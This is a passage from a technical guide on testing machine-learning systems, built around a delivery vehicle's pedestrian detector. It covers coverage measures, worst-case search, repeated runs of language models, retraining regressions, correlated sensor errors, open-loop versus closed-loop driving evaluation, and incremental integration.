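Once the team can judge the detector's outputs, it can test as many pictures as it likes, but it also needs to know which conditions the pictures leave out. Combinatorial coverage measures this using factors that the testers choose. For the detector, the factors might be light (day, dusk or night), weather (dry or rain), clothing (pale or dark) and distance (near or far). These give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. A pair is one value from each of two factors, such as night and rain. Light forms six pairs with each of the other three factors, which makes 18. Weather and clothing form four pairs, as do weather and distance, and clothing and distance, which makes another 12 and a total of 30. Pairwise coverage is the fraction of these 30 pairs that occur in the test set.

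Each picture contains six pairs, so a few well-chosen kinds of picture can cover them all:

| Light | Weather | Clothing | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Dry | Pale | Near |
| Day | Rain | Dark | Far |
| Dusk | Dry | Pale | Far |
| Dusk | Rain | Dark | Near |
| Night | Dry | Dark | Near |
| Night | Rain | Pale | Far |

These six kinds of picture reach 100% pairwise coverage with a quarter of the 24 combinations. But they include only 24 of the 44 possible triples, and none shows a person in dark clothes at dusk in dry weather, so a detector that fails only in that situation would pass. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that interactions of six or fewer factors cause most failures in conventional software, which is why testing small combinations works there. Testers have less reason to expect that small combinations will cause most of a neural network's failures.

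In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) tested whether such counts predict errors. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They checked each rotated picture for pairs of factor values that never occurred in the upright pictures. At 15 degrees, the network correctly read 96% of digits with only familiar pairs and 81% of those with at least one new pair. At 45 degrees, the figures were 49% and 18%. The method needs no access to the network, so a buyer without rights to the model can use it.

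Initial experiments with three factors (the digit, whether it contained a closed loop, and how much ink it had) found no relationship between coverage and error. Rotation hardly changes loops or ink. The relationship appeared only after the researchers added a fourth factor, taken from a separate network that grouped pictures by appearance. Someone who lists factors for the delivery vehicle can make the same mistake by forgetting umbrellas. The sign would be a cluster of street failures that share something not on the list.

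Neuron coverage is measured inside the network, so testers do not need to list factors. *DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) introduced it as the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input, by analogy with the share of code lines that a test executes. A standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits reached between 58% and 84% coverage in the paper's three digit-reading networks. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) illustrates this with a small network that has 67% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

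Harel-Canada and colleagues then tested whether raising neuron coverage makes tests better. They modified two methods of generating adversarial examples so that the pictures would also activate more neurons, and produced 2,095 test sets for eight networks. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of defects found, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural pictures. They counted successful adversarial attacks as defects, so the study is weaker evidence about ordinary misses, and they do not call the measure useless. But their findings are a good reason not to generate tests by maximising neuron coverage.

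Researchers have since proposed many replacements. *ADEPT* (2026), a software framework that collects such measures, includes four main alternatives:

- Surprise adequacy compares the network's internal activity on a test input with its activity on the training data. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, explains that a good test set should range from familiar inputs to very different ones.
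- Input distribution coverage uses a second network to summarise the inputs and then counts combinations of the summary's features.
- Boundary coverage measures how well the tests explore inputs near the point where the network's decision changes.
- Mutation scores measure how many deliberately damaged versions of the model, or of the program that trains it, the tests can distinguish from the original.

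Measures based on neurons still have problems. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examine a leading successor that measures how widely neuron outputs vary. Its value can fall when testers add tests. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100, but adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The measure's inventors proposed updating the value only when it rises, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found differences of up to 10.42% from order alone. The measure also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

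*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song et al., 2026) found that coverage criteria for language models usually reflected the diversity of a test set, in 26 of 33 configurations for one kind of diversity and 30 of 33 for another. But the criteria were almost useless for finding errors. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise.

For the delivery vehicle, counting combinations of operating conditions seems the best first choice, because if a pair such as rain at night is missing, the team knows which pictures to collect. They can't work that out from knowing that a neuron was inactive. Measures that use the network's internals may still help a team choose which of its millions of unlabelled pictures to label next. Testers should be suspicious of any measure that keeps rising while they find no new kinds of failure.

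### Average and worst cases

Designed experiments are better at estimating average performance than worst-case performance. Suppose testers measure recall at dusk at 10, 20 and 30 metres and get 98%, 95% and 92%. The three results lie on a straight line, which predicts 96.5% at 15 metres. The statistical software reports a narrow margin of error because it bases the margin on how closely the tested points fit the line. But if recall drops to 40% between 14 and 16 metres because dark coats blend into a row of hedges there, neither the line nor the margin will reveal it. The Department of Defense guidebook describes such holes in the performance envelope.

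Testers can start looking for worst cases in the data they already have by calculating recall for each of the 24 combinations of conditions. The lowest result may be due to chance. If every combination has 40 pedestrians and the detector's true recall is 95% in all of them, there is a 69% chance that at least one combination will show recall of 87.5% or less. The team should therefore collect new pictures for the worst combination and test the detector on them before reporting a weakness.

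Adversarial search looks for failures more actively. In projected gradient descent, one of the two methods that Harel-Canada and colleagues adapted, a program calculates how to change each pixel to increase the network's error. It takes a small step in that direction, cuts back any change that exceeds a fixed limit, and repeats. Testers need the network's parameters to do this. With only black-box access, they can change the scene instead, for instance by moving a dummy or the sun in a simulator and keeping the changes that lower the detector's score. These changes are also more realistic than changes to individual pixels.

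A search can show that a failure exists, but not how often it will occur on the streets, and an unsuccessful search doesn't rule failures out. Formal bounds can rule them out within stated limits. Suppose a tiny network calculates its pedestrian score as 2a − b from two inputs, a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, and reports a pedestrian if the score is at least 0.5. The score is 0.9. If each input can change by at most 0.1, the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6. The network will therefore report the pedestrian for every change up to that size, including the infinitely many that haven't been tested.

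In a large network, simple bounds like this loosen with every layer until they allow almost any score. More exact methods take much more computing. The bounds also usually cover small changes to given pictures, and a new coat changes a picture far more. Borg and colleagues limited themselves to testing because they considered it much more mature than formal verification for networks like theirs. The delivery company might still use a bound for a limited claim, such as that slight sensor noise cannot remove a particular box.

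A team that has confused average with worst-case performance usually finds out when the component fails in one condition after passing in all the similar ones. Reporting the average, the worst confirmed combination of conditions and the failures found by search separately makes this confusion less likely.

### Repeating runs

All these results depend on the component giving the same output when a tester repeats a test. A detector with fixed parameters usually does this for a stored picture. Language models vary more. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to the probabilities of the possible tokens. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the model should always choose the most probable token.

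Outputs vary even at temperature 0. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when identical prompts were repeated at this setting, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 did so in about 9%. One cause is that computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the computer processes together (the batch size). *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect across several processor types and batch sizes and found it negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and largest for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model has plausible alternatives.

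A model's answers can differ in wording without differing in result. O'Brien suggests plotting how many distinct answers a repeated prompt produces and marking which are acceptable. Ten different good summaries are fine, but a chatbot that grants a refund in six runs and refuses it in four has a fault that testers would probably misjudge from a single run. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that when Terragni's group reran failed metamorphic tests ten times, 62% failed in most of the runs, but only 28% failed in all ten. Repetition did not help to identify false alarms, which failed all ten runs about as often as genuine failures did.

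Evidence is mixed on how much overall scores vary between repeated runs. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, cites earlier work in which accuracy varied by a few percentage points across runs at fixed settings, most of all for models that write out long reasoning. It advises readers not to rank models whose scores differ by less than 5 points. But in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), three runs of GPT-5 all had success rates close to 96%, even though the number of valid test cases differed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements. An overall score can be stable because changes in individual results cancel out, so testers have to measure the variation for their own model and task.

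They can then calculate how many repeats they need. Suppose a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of s points, and testers want to detect a true difference of d points between two models. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 95% confidence level, each model needs about

n = 2 × (2.8 × s / d)²

runs. If s is 2 points, a difference of 5 points takes 3 runs per model, a difference of 2 points takes 16, and a difference of 1 point takes 63.

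Repeating a test removes only the uncertainty that comes from variation between runs. If two models each answer a different set of 500 questions and get about 90% right, the choice of questions alone makes the difference between their scores uncertain by 3.7 percentage points either way, however often testers repeat the questions. Giving both models the same questions usually narrows this margin, because a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Teams that skip these calculations often discover the uncertainty when they rerun a comparison and the other model scores higher.

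### Retesting after retraining

Comparing results case by case is even more useful when the company replaces the detector. Suppose the old version found 9,500 of 10,000 pedestrians in the test set and the new one finds 9,600:

| | New version finds | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version found | 9,300 | 200 |
| Old version missed | 300 | 200 |

Recall has risen from 95% to 96%, which is too large an improvement to be due to chance. But the new version also misses 200 pedestrians whom the old one found. The company may accept this trade-off if most of them are distant figures, but it should not if 60 are children within 8 metres of the vehicle. Average recall would be the same in both cases, so testers need to examine the 200 new misses against the requirements for distance and timing.

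Alenezi's statistical gate, which limits the chance of accepting an unacceptable version, would pass this detector if recall were the gate's only measure. The company can add a second condition, for example that the new version must find every pedestrian in time in each of 300 short street recordings. Developers who know these recordings will be tempted to train on them, so the testers should keep some secret and replace them regularly.

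Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an unacceptable detector will pass. If each unacceptable detector has a 5% chance of passing, and developers submit ten in turn, each tested on fresh pictures, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A log of rejected versions lets an evaluator see how many attempts came before the successful one.

Labelling new pictures for every release is expensive, so Terragni suggests rerunning metamorphic tests whenever the model, its prompt or its surroundings change, and checking whether the failure rate changes. If the old detector failed the mirror-image test on 2% of unlabelled pictures and the new one fails on 5%, the team should investigate the increase, even if some of the failures are false alarms.

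Errors introduced by retraining typically show up as complaints about situations the system used to handle, while the published average score stays the same or improves. They may also appear in another component. An engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) warned that changes to a model can cause drastic changes elsewhere in the system.

The network can change after its last test even without retraining. To run it on a small processor, engineers often convert it to another format or store its parameters with fewer digits. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite an analysis of 304 deployment faults, about 48% of which arose during conversion. They note that some differences in output are expected and are not faults. The delivery company's testers should therefore run the original and converted detectors on the same pictures, check whether any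 differences are missed pedestrians, and measure processing time on the vehicle's own computer.

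## Joining the parts: how errors combine and what component scores predict

Suppose the detector passes its component test with 95% recall, so it misses the pedestrian in 5% of the pictures that contain one. How often the vehicle fails to stop in time depends on whether those misses are isolated or consecutive. At 25 km/h, the vehicle needs 7.8 metres to stop, plus 1.4 metres for each consecutive miss. If a pedestrian steps into the road 21 metres ahead, the vehicle can still stop in time after nine consecutive misses but not after ten.

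If misses are independent, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion encounters. But suppose the detector never sees 1% of pedestrians, perhaps because their coats blend into the hedges, and misses each of the others in a random 4% of pictures. Recall is still about 95%, provided that each pedestrian appears in about the same number of pictures, but the vehicle fails in about 1 encounter in 100.

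Real detectors probably fall between these cases. The middle row of the table assumes that after one miss, the chance of missing the same person in the next picture is 60%.

| Pattern of misses (recall is 95% in every row) | Pedestrian 12 metres ahead: fails after 4 misses | Pedestrian 21 metres ahead: fails after 10 misses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 60% chance that another miss follows a miss | 1 in 93 | 1 in 2,000 |
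| 1% of pedestrians never seen, other misses scattered | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Extra distance greatly reduces the chance of missing a pedestrian if the detector's misses are independent, but it doesn't help if the detector never sees that pedestrian. A tester who multiplies a 5% miss rate by itself ten times has assumed, without testing, that the misses are independent.

Testers cannot distinguish the three rows using separate photographs. They need video and a count by pedestrian as well as by picture, because a thousand pictures of 20 people are evidence about only 20 people. For a 95% chance of including at least one of the 1% of pedestrians who are never seen, the video has to show 299 different people.

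### Two sensors that fail together

The company might add a radar and have the vehicle brake if either sensor detects somebody. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of pedestrians. If p is the miss rate of each sensor and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss the same person is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If a camera and a radar each miss 1% of people and their errors are uncorrelated, both miss the same person 0.01% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, the rate is 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.0099, or about 0.31%, which is 31 times as high. The radar then misses 31% of the people the camera misses, instead of 1%.

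One shared blind spot is enough to produce that correlation. The detector never learned to find half-hidden pedestrians, and a parked steel van can also hide a person beside it from the radar. If 0.3% of pedestrians are half hidden by such a van and both sensors miss all of them, the correlation is about 0.3, even if all other misses are independent.

Separate tests of the two sensors don't measure the correlation between their misses. If each sensor misses 1% of pedestrians, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 1%, and at 1% the radar would add nothing. To measure the correlation, testers have to record both sensors on the same pedestrians. Among 10,000 pedestrians, they would expect one joint miss if the sensors were independent and about 31 if the correlation were 0.3, so a set of this size is easily large enough to distinguish the two cases.

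False alarms combine in the opposite way. If each sensor reports a nonexistent pedestrian in 0.1% of the 18,000 pictures an hour, and the two rarely do so at the same moment, the vehicle brakes needlessly about 36 times an hour, compared with 18 with one sensor. Requiring both sensors to agree would nearly eliminate these stops, but the vehicle would then miss any pedestrian that either sensor missed.

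### When improving one part makes the whole worse

Learned components adapt to one another's behavior, so replacing one with a better one often defies engineers' expectation that the system will improve, or at least get no worse. *Hidden technical debt in machine learning systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) summarizes this entanglement as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model with several inputs learns how much weight to give each one in the presence of the rest, so if the distribution of one input changes, the right weights for the others may change too.

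Suppose a model uses a traffic estimate and the amount of rain to predict when a parcel will arrive. The company that supplies the traffic estimate then starts accounting for rain, which makes its estimate more accurate. The arrival model now counts the rain twice, so its predictions get worse.

Retraining the arrival model would solve that problem, but retraining does not always work. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied a system that finds cars and pedestrians with two side-by-side cameras. The first network estimates each point's disparity, which is how far the point shifts between the left and right images. Fixed code converts disparity into distance, and further networks, the detectors, use the result to find the objects. Wu and colleagues replaced the first network with one trained towards a different goal, which cut the average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21.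 They then retrained the detectors on the new outputs.

The table gives the average precision, a detection score out of 100, for one of the two detector designs tested. The last column uses the true disparities instead of a network's estimates.

| Detector | Original disparity network | Improved disparity network | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Pedestrians within 20 metres, after training on all distances | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
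| Pedestrians within 20 metres, after training on that range only | 30.53 | 34.20 | 55.19 |

Car detection got worse because the average disparity error was the wrong measure for cars. Distance is a constant divided by disparity. If the constant is 400, a point 10 metres away has a disparity of 40, and an underestimate of 1.2 puts it at 10.3 metres. A point 50 metres away has a disparity of 8, and the same error puts it at nearly 59 metres. The improved network's error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres but rose from 1.12 to 1.20 beyond 40 metres, and most cars in the data were relatively far away.

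The pedestrian result has a different cause, since the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparities were better. Wu and colleagues suspected that the noisier shapes of distant pedestrians made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they removed distant pedestrians from the detector's training data, the improved network helped pedestrian detection.

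To separate such causes, they split the later model's error into parts. Write R(w, v) for the error of a later model w that works on the outputs of an earlier model v, and R* for the lowest error that any system could achieve. Let w† be the best conceivable later model for v's outputs, and w_H the best one of the type that the engineers chose. Then

R(w, v) − R* = [R(w†, v) − R*] + [R(w_H, v) − R(w†, v)] + [R(w, v) − R(w_H, v)]

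The first bracket is information that v's outputs lack, such as accurate distances to far-off cars. The second is what the chosen type of model cannot express, for instance because it can only draw straight boundaries between classes. The third is what the model failed to learn from limited training data. Improving v can raise any of the three, but only the first is visible in v's outputs.

The effect was about one point for cars with either detector design. For pedestrians, it was nearly seven points with one design. With the other, the pedestrian score hardly changed when detections were scored in three dimensions and fell by about two points when they were scored from above. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that improving an early model often helps the later ones, but they found that it does not always do so.

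A system with two early models can also lose the benefit of their making different errors. Suppose the company retrains its camera detector on pictures that a program labels automatically from radar echoes. The new detector misses only 0.8% of pedestrians instead of 1%, so it scores better on its own test. But the program did not label pedestrians who returned no echo, so the detector has learned to ignore many of the people the radar also misses. If the correlation between the two detectors' misses rises from zero to 0.3, the joint miss rate rises about 27-fold, from 0.01% to 0.27%.

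### Finding the part worth fixing

When every part of a system is imperfect, it can be hard to tell which one caused an error. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies a system that captions photographs. A visual detector lists words for what it recognises in the photograph. A language model, which has no access to the photograph, turns the words into 500 likely sentences. A reranker then picks the sentence that best fits the photograph.

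The researchers paid online workers to correct the output of one part at a time on 1,000 photographs. They fed the corrections back into the system, let the remaining parts run as usual, and had workers judge the final captions.

| Part that workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
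| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three parts | 86.9% |

The system's designers had assumed that improving the detector would help most, but correcting the reranker helped more. The exercise cost $1,850, probably much less than building a better detector and only then learning this.

Correcting the detector's list of activities brought no benefit. The drop of 0.7 points amounts to seven photographs, too few to establish that the corrections did harm overall. But individual cases show how a correction can make a caption worse when the language model cannot use accurate information about an unusual scene. In one photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers corrected the list, the language model gave a bear in glasses such a low probability that it wrote about a person instead.

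These percentages are upper limits on what engineers could gain, because the workers' corrections stand in for nearly perfect parts. Improving the reranker alone also has a limit, because for about 19% of the photographs, none of its ten best sentences was satisfactory.

### Do open-loop scores predict driving?

Driving offers the best evidence on how well component scores predict the behaviour of a whole system, because researchers can test the same network on recordings and then let it drive in a simulator. Most of the driving studies concern networks that steer or plan a path, so they bear only indirectly on the delivery vehicle, whose learned component is a detector.

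The same average steering error can have very different effects on a car's path, depending on how the individual errors combine. Suppose a network's steering is wrong by 2.5 degrees in every picture. If the errors alternate between left and right five times a second, a car at 30 km/h wanders by about 7 centimetres. If they all point left, it is about a metre off course after 2.7 seconds. An open-loop test doesn't reveal this drift, because the next recorded picture shows the view from the middle of the lane whatever the network did.

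Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 steering networks for *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) and saved each one at several stages of training. They measured each version's steering error on recordings, then counted how many trips it completed in a simulated town not used in training. The correlation between squared steering error and success had a magnitude of only 0.39. Of two networks with similar errors on recordings, one completed most of its trips and the other crashed in every one, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction.

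These correlations cover only the half of the networks with the lowest errors. Leaving out the bad networks tends to lower a correlation, so these correlations understate how well the error separates good networks from bad ones. But developers usually have to choose among good networks.

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, looked at individual situations instead of averages. They extended *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) from two steering networks to three. They ran 90 simulated scenarios, chosen to cover every pair of values of 32 road, weather and traffic attributes. A network passed the open-loop test if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the middle of its lane. The two tests gave different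 results in 46%, 63% and 60% of the scenarios for the three networks.

Nearly all the disagreements went the same way. Adding up the counts for the three networks gives:

| | Stayed near the middle of the lane | Strayed too far |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the open-loop test | 44 | 150 |
| Failed the open-loop test | 2 | 74 |

Of the runs that failed the open-loop test, 97% also strayed when the network drove, as did 77% of those that passed. A bad component score was therefore strong evidence that a network would stray, but a good one barely changed what a tester should expect, since 83% of all runs strayed. These were public networks from a 2016 competition, and one of them coped poorly with simulated pictures, so the failure rates are a poor guide to current cars.

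Ul Haq and colleagues also tried to find conditions under which offline testing would be enough without online testing. They used more than 700 scenarios and around 350 hours of simulation to learn rules such as "on straight, paved roads, the two tests agree". No rule that predicted agreement was right more than 71% of the time, and the rules for one network did not hold for the others.

The relationship can even be negative. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner's path for the next eight seconds matches the human driver's. The closed-loop score measures collisions, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules while the planner drives for 15 seconds. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

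| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open, a small learned network | 86 | 54 |
| IDM, a set of driving rules more than 20 years old | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed, which simulates 15 rule-based paths and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid, PDM-Closed with learned changes to the later part of the path | 84 | 92 |
| Replay of the human driver's own path | 100 | 80 |

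The rule-based planners scored badly on recordings partly because they sometimes chose a different lane from the human driver, which is usually harmless. The learned network chose the same lane as the human but gradually drifted off the road. Even the human's path scored only 80 in closed-loop simulation when the other cars reacted to it, because the human had driven it among cars that behaved differently.

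In nuPlan, the controller that steers the car uses only the first two seconds of each planned path. Dauner and colleagues therefore designed their hybrid planner to leave those two seconds to the rules and let a network adjust the rest. Adding the network doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 but left the closed-loop score at 92, because it changed only the part of the plan that the controller doesn't use. A tester could have predicted this result by knowing how the controller works, which the scores alone don't reveal.

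The comparison may make the rule-based planner look better than it is. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, cautions that the other simulated cars follow IDM too, which could give an IDM planner an unfair advantage. This cannot explain most of the gap, because PDM-Closed scored 93 and PDM-Open 50 when the other cars repeated their recorded movements. PDM-Closed also picks its path with a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's scoring, and that objection is harder to dismiss.

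### Better open-loop measures

The best reply to these studies is that they used poor measures on poor recordings, and Codevilla and colleagues' own results partly support it. When they added recordings from two cameras that faced 30 degrees to the left and right, the correlation between steering error and success rose from 0.39 to 0.77. The sideways views resemble what a car sees after it has drifted, so they test whether the network would steer back. Counting how often the error exceeded a tenth of the driver's steering angle also worked better than squared error, identifying the best-driving network in 10 of 12 comparisons rather than 6.

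Some of these gains did not hold on longer and busier simulated routes. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 driving models on such routes and compared older open-loop measures with a driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and other violations. The two measures that had done best in the 2018 study had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score.

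Their own measure gives more weight to errors in situations where the model is uncertain. They run the network several times on the same picture, each time with a random selection of its units switched off, calculate the variance u of the answers, and weight each error in proportion to u raised to a chosen power. An error at a confusing junction therefore counts much more than one on an empty straight road, where the answers all agree. This weighting raised the correlation to 0.69. Using several separately trained networks instead of switching off units raised it to 0.80.

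A correlation of 0.80 would be useful for deciding which models to put through expensive closed-loop tests, but it leaves about 36% of the variation in driving scores unexplained (1 − 0.80² = 0.36). The 82 models were variants of a single design, and the measure includes weights that Aich and colleagues optimised, so a trial on unrelated models would be more convincing. In their trials with small remote-controlled cars, the new measure did best in short staged scenarios, but on longer routes the plain average error tracked the driving score more closely.

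Aich and colleagues cite work by Schreier and others in which the nuScenes Detection Score, a composite measure, predicted driving performance in simulation better than other detection measures did. This is encouraging for the delivery company, but a detection score would still have to count consecutive misses to distinguish the cases in the opening table.

According to *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026), developers still commonly train and evaluate learned planners open-loop, against recorded human driving. The paper cites one study in which the car's own speed and motion, without any view of the road, largely explained open-loop scores, and another in which planners with strong open-loop results collided when other road users interacted with them.

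### Benchmark scores and real work

Language models have a similar gap between scores on separate questions and performance on whole tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports how six models performed on real tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest index scores.

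The best models had also fallen short in October. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the previous models from the same two companies, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Their index scores were also close, at 164 and 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). But GPT-6 Astra was better at mathematics and Fable 5.1 at software engineering, so two models with the same average can suit different jobs.

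Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between performance on benchmarks and on real work. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks, and real tasks also require a model to gather context and use tools. The evidence is still thin because the October round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, so a single task could move a model's average by as much as nine points.

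### Joining the parts one at a time

If component scores do not settle how the vehicle will behave, testers have to join the parts and watch. They learn most if they add one part at a time and repeat the same encounters after each addition, so that any new problem points to the latest part or its connections. For the delivery vehicle, the order could be:

1. Run the tracker on recorded video, using boxes that people drew, and compare its position estimates with the pedestrians' measured positions.
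2. Replace the drawn boxes with the detector's and repeat the comparison.
3. Connect the planner in a simulator, first with true positions and then with the tracker's.
4. Install everything on the vehicle's own computer, with the real camera and brakes, and drive at dummies on a track.

The first two steps can use recordings, because neither the detector nor the tracker moves the vehicle. From the third step on, the tests have to be closed-loop.

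At each connection, the testers record every message's content, the time of the measurement behind it and the time it arrived. These records reveal many integration faults before they cause a failure on the track. One such fault is an outdated position. At 25 km/h, a delay of a fifth of a second puts the vehicle 1.4 metres closer to the pedestrian than its position in the planner's data. Another is an empty message. When the detector runs late, the software may send the tracker an empty list of boxes, the same message it would send for an empty street. Three late pictures would then use up the tracker's memory just as three misses would.

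Changing several parts at once can waste a lot of work. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of fake medical images that repeatedly proposes and tests changes to itself. In one round, it accepted seven changes together, each of which had been safe individually. The combination shifted the detector's balance so that it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, and ten more rounds did not fix this. If the changes had been added one at a time, the developers would at least have known when the balance shifted.

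Integration also has to start again when a learned component changes. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) contrasts this with traditional systems, which can move from unit tests to integration and operational tests without necessarily going back. The delivery vehicle gets a new detector every three months, so the team has to repeat at least the second and later steps four times a year. Saved messages reduce this work, because the team can run the old and new detectors on the same video and concentrate on the encounters where the tracker's estimates differ.

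### Replacing a part with a perfect or faulty one

Once the parts run together, testers can swap one of them for a stand-in, as Nushi and colleagues did with their online workers. A simulator makes this easy, since it knows where every simulated pedestrian is. Suppose the team runs the same 1,000 encounters in four configurations, with these results:

| Configuration | Failures to stop | Unnecessary stops |
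|---|---|---|
| All parts as installed | 24 | 20 |
| True boxes in place of the detector's | 9 | 4 |
| True positions in place of the detector and tracker | 6 | 2 |
| Installed detector, but the tracker remembers people for six pictures instead of three | 11 | 47 |

A perfect detector would prevent 15 of the 24 failures. Six would remain even with perfect knowledge of where everybody is, so the team should look for their cause in the planner or the brakes, or check whether anything could have stopped the vehicle in time. The last row shows that the part at fault isn't always the easiest one to change. A small edit to the tracker prevents almost as many failures as a perfect detector would, but it also makes the vehicle brake for people who have already left the road.

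The team should compare individual encounters as well as totals. Replacing the detector's output with true boxes might prevent 17 failures and cause two new ones. Those two are worth investigating because they suggest that the tracker or planner has come to depend on the detector's mistakes.

No real detector will match a perfect stand-in, and the results for a perfect part may not resemble those for a slightly better part. Nushi and colleagues suggest simulating imperfect corrections too. The delivery company could restore half of the missing boxes and see whether about half of the benefit appears. Dauner and colleagues tested their planners with perfect knowledge of the surrounding traffic, so a closed-loop score of 92 excludes the effect of detector mistakes.

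The team can also use deliberately faulty stand-ins to find out how bad a part can get before the vehicle fails. For example, they can start from the true boxes and build two artificial detectors, each with 95% recall. One drops boxes at random, and the other drops every box for 50 of the 1,000 pedestrians. If everyone steps out at least 12 metres ahead of the vehicle, the first should cause almost no extra failures and the second about 50. If the first causes many, something after the detector is more fragile than the design suggests. The same method works for late messages, false boxes and boxes drawn slightly too low.

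Replacing one part at a time with a perfect version can miss problems that exist only in combination. Two changes that achieve nothing separately may help a lot together, for example a more accurate list of activities and a language model that can describe unusual scenes. With three parts, each either the installed version or a perfect one, the team can run all eight configurations. With ten parts there are 1,024, but the team can test just the installed system, the ten single replacements and the 45 pairs. That makes 56 configurations, which the team can usually run in a simulator.

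### When component scores are enough

Component tests are still useful. Judging by the 97% figure from Ul Haq and colleagues, a poor score is often enough reason to reject a part without building anything around it. Component tests can also reduce a long list of candidates to a few, if the team has checked that scores correlate with closed-loop behaviour on its own system.

A good component score can stand in for a system test when the rest of the system does little to change the component's errors. The hospital service that sorts X-rays is closer to this case than the vehicle is, because its answer about one patient does not affect the next patient's X-ray, and it has no tracker that could lose a person already detected. If the test X-rays resemble the hospital's own and the software reports the network's results unchanged, a network that misses 5% of fractures in the test will miss about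 5% in service. The number of patients who go untreated also depends on what the radiologists do with the results.

Component scores are also enough when engineers have established what the rest of the system can tolerate. If they have shown that the vehicle stops correctly whenever a distance sensor is accurate to within 10 centimetres, they need to test a supplier's replacement sensor only for that accuracy, its timing and its message format. The delivery company could set a similar limit for its detector, such as no more than three misses in a row for any pedestrian beyond 12 metres. It would then have to test the detector against that limit on video of many different people, and an average recall of 95% would not be enough to show that the detector meets it.

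## Testing the complete system with its operators and agents

How often the operator of a delivery vehicle presses stop in time depends on what the video shows, how many vehicles she is watching and how often she has had to intervene that week. Software agents are similarly difficult to test, because an agent's next input depends on which tools it has called and what they returned. Testers who examine an operator or an agent in isolation will learn little about how either behaves at work.

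### Comparing the person, the system and both

A joint test needs results for the person alone, the system alone, and the two together, all on the same cases. For the delivery vehicle, a simulator can supply all three. The operator drives remotely from the video, then the vehicle drives with the stop button disconnected, and then it drives while the operator watches.

Suppose a hospital tests its X-ray service on 200 X-rays. Radiologists working alone judge 80% correctly, the software alone 90%, and radiologists who see the software's answers 88%. If the hospital measured only the radiologists, with and without the software, it would find a gain of eight points but miss that the software did two points better alone. If the law requires a radiologist to decide, the eight-point gain is still the relevant measure.

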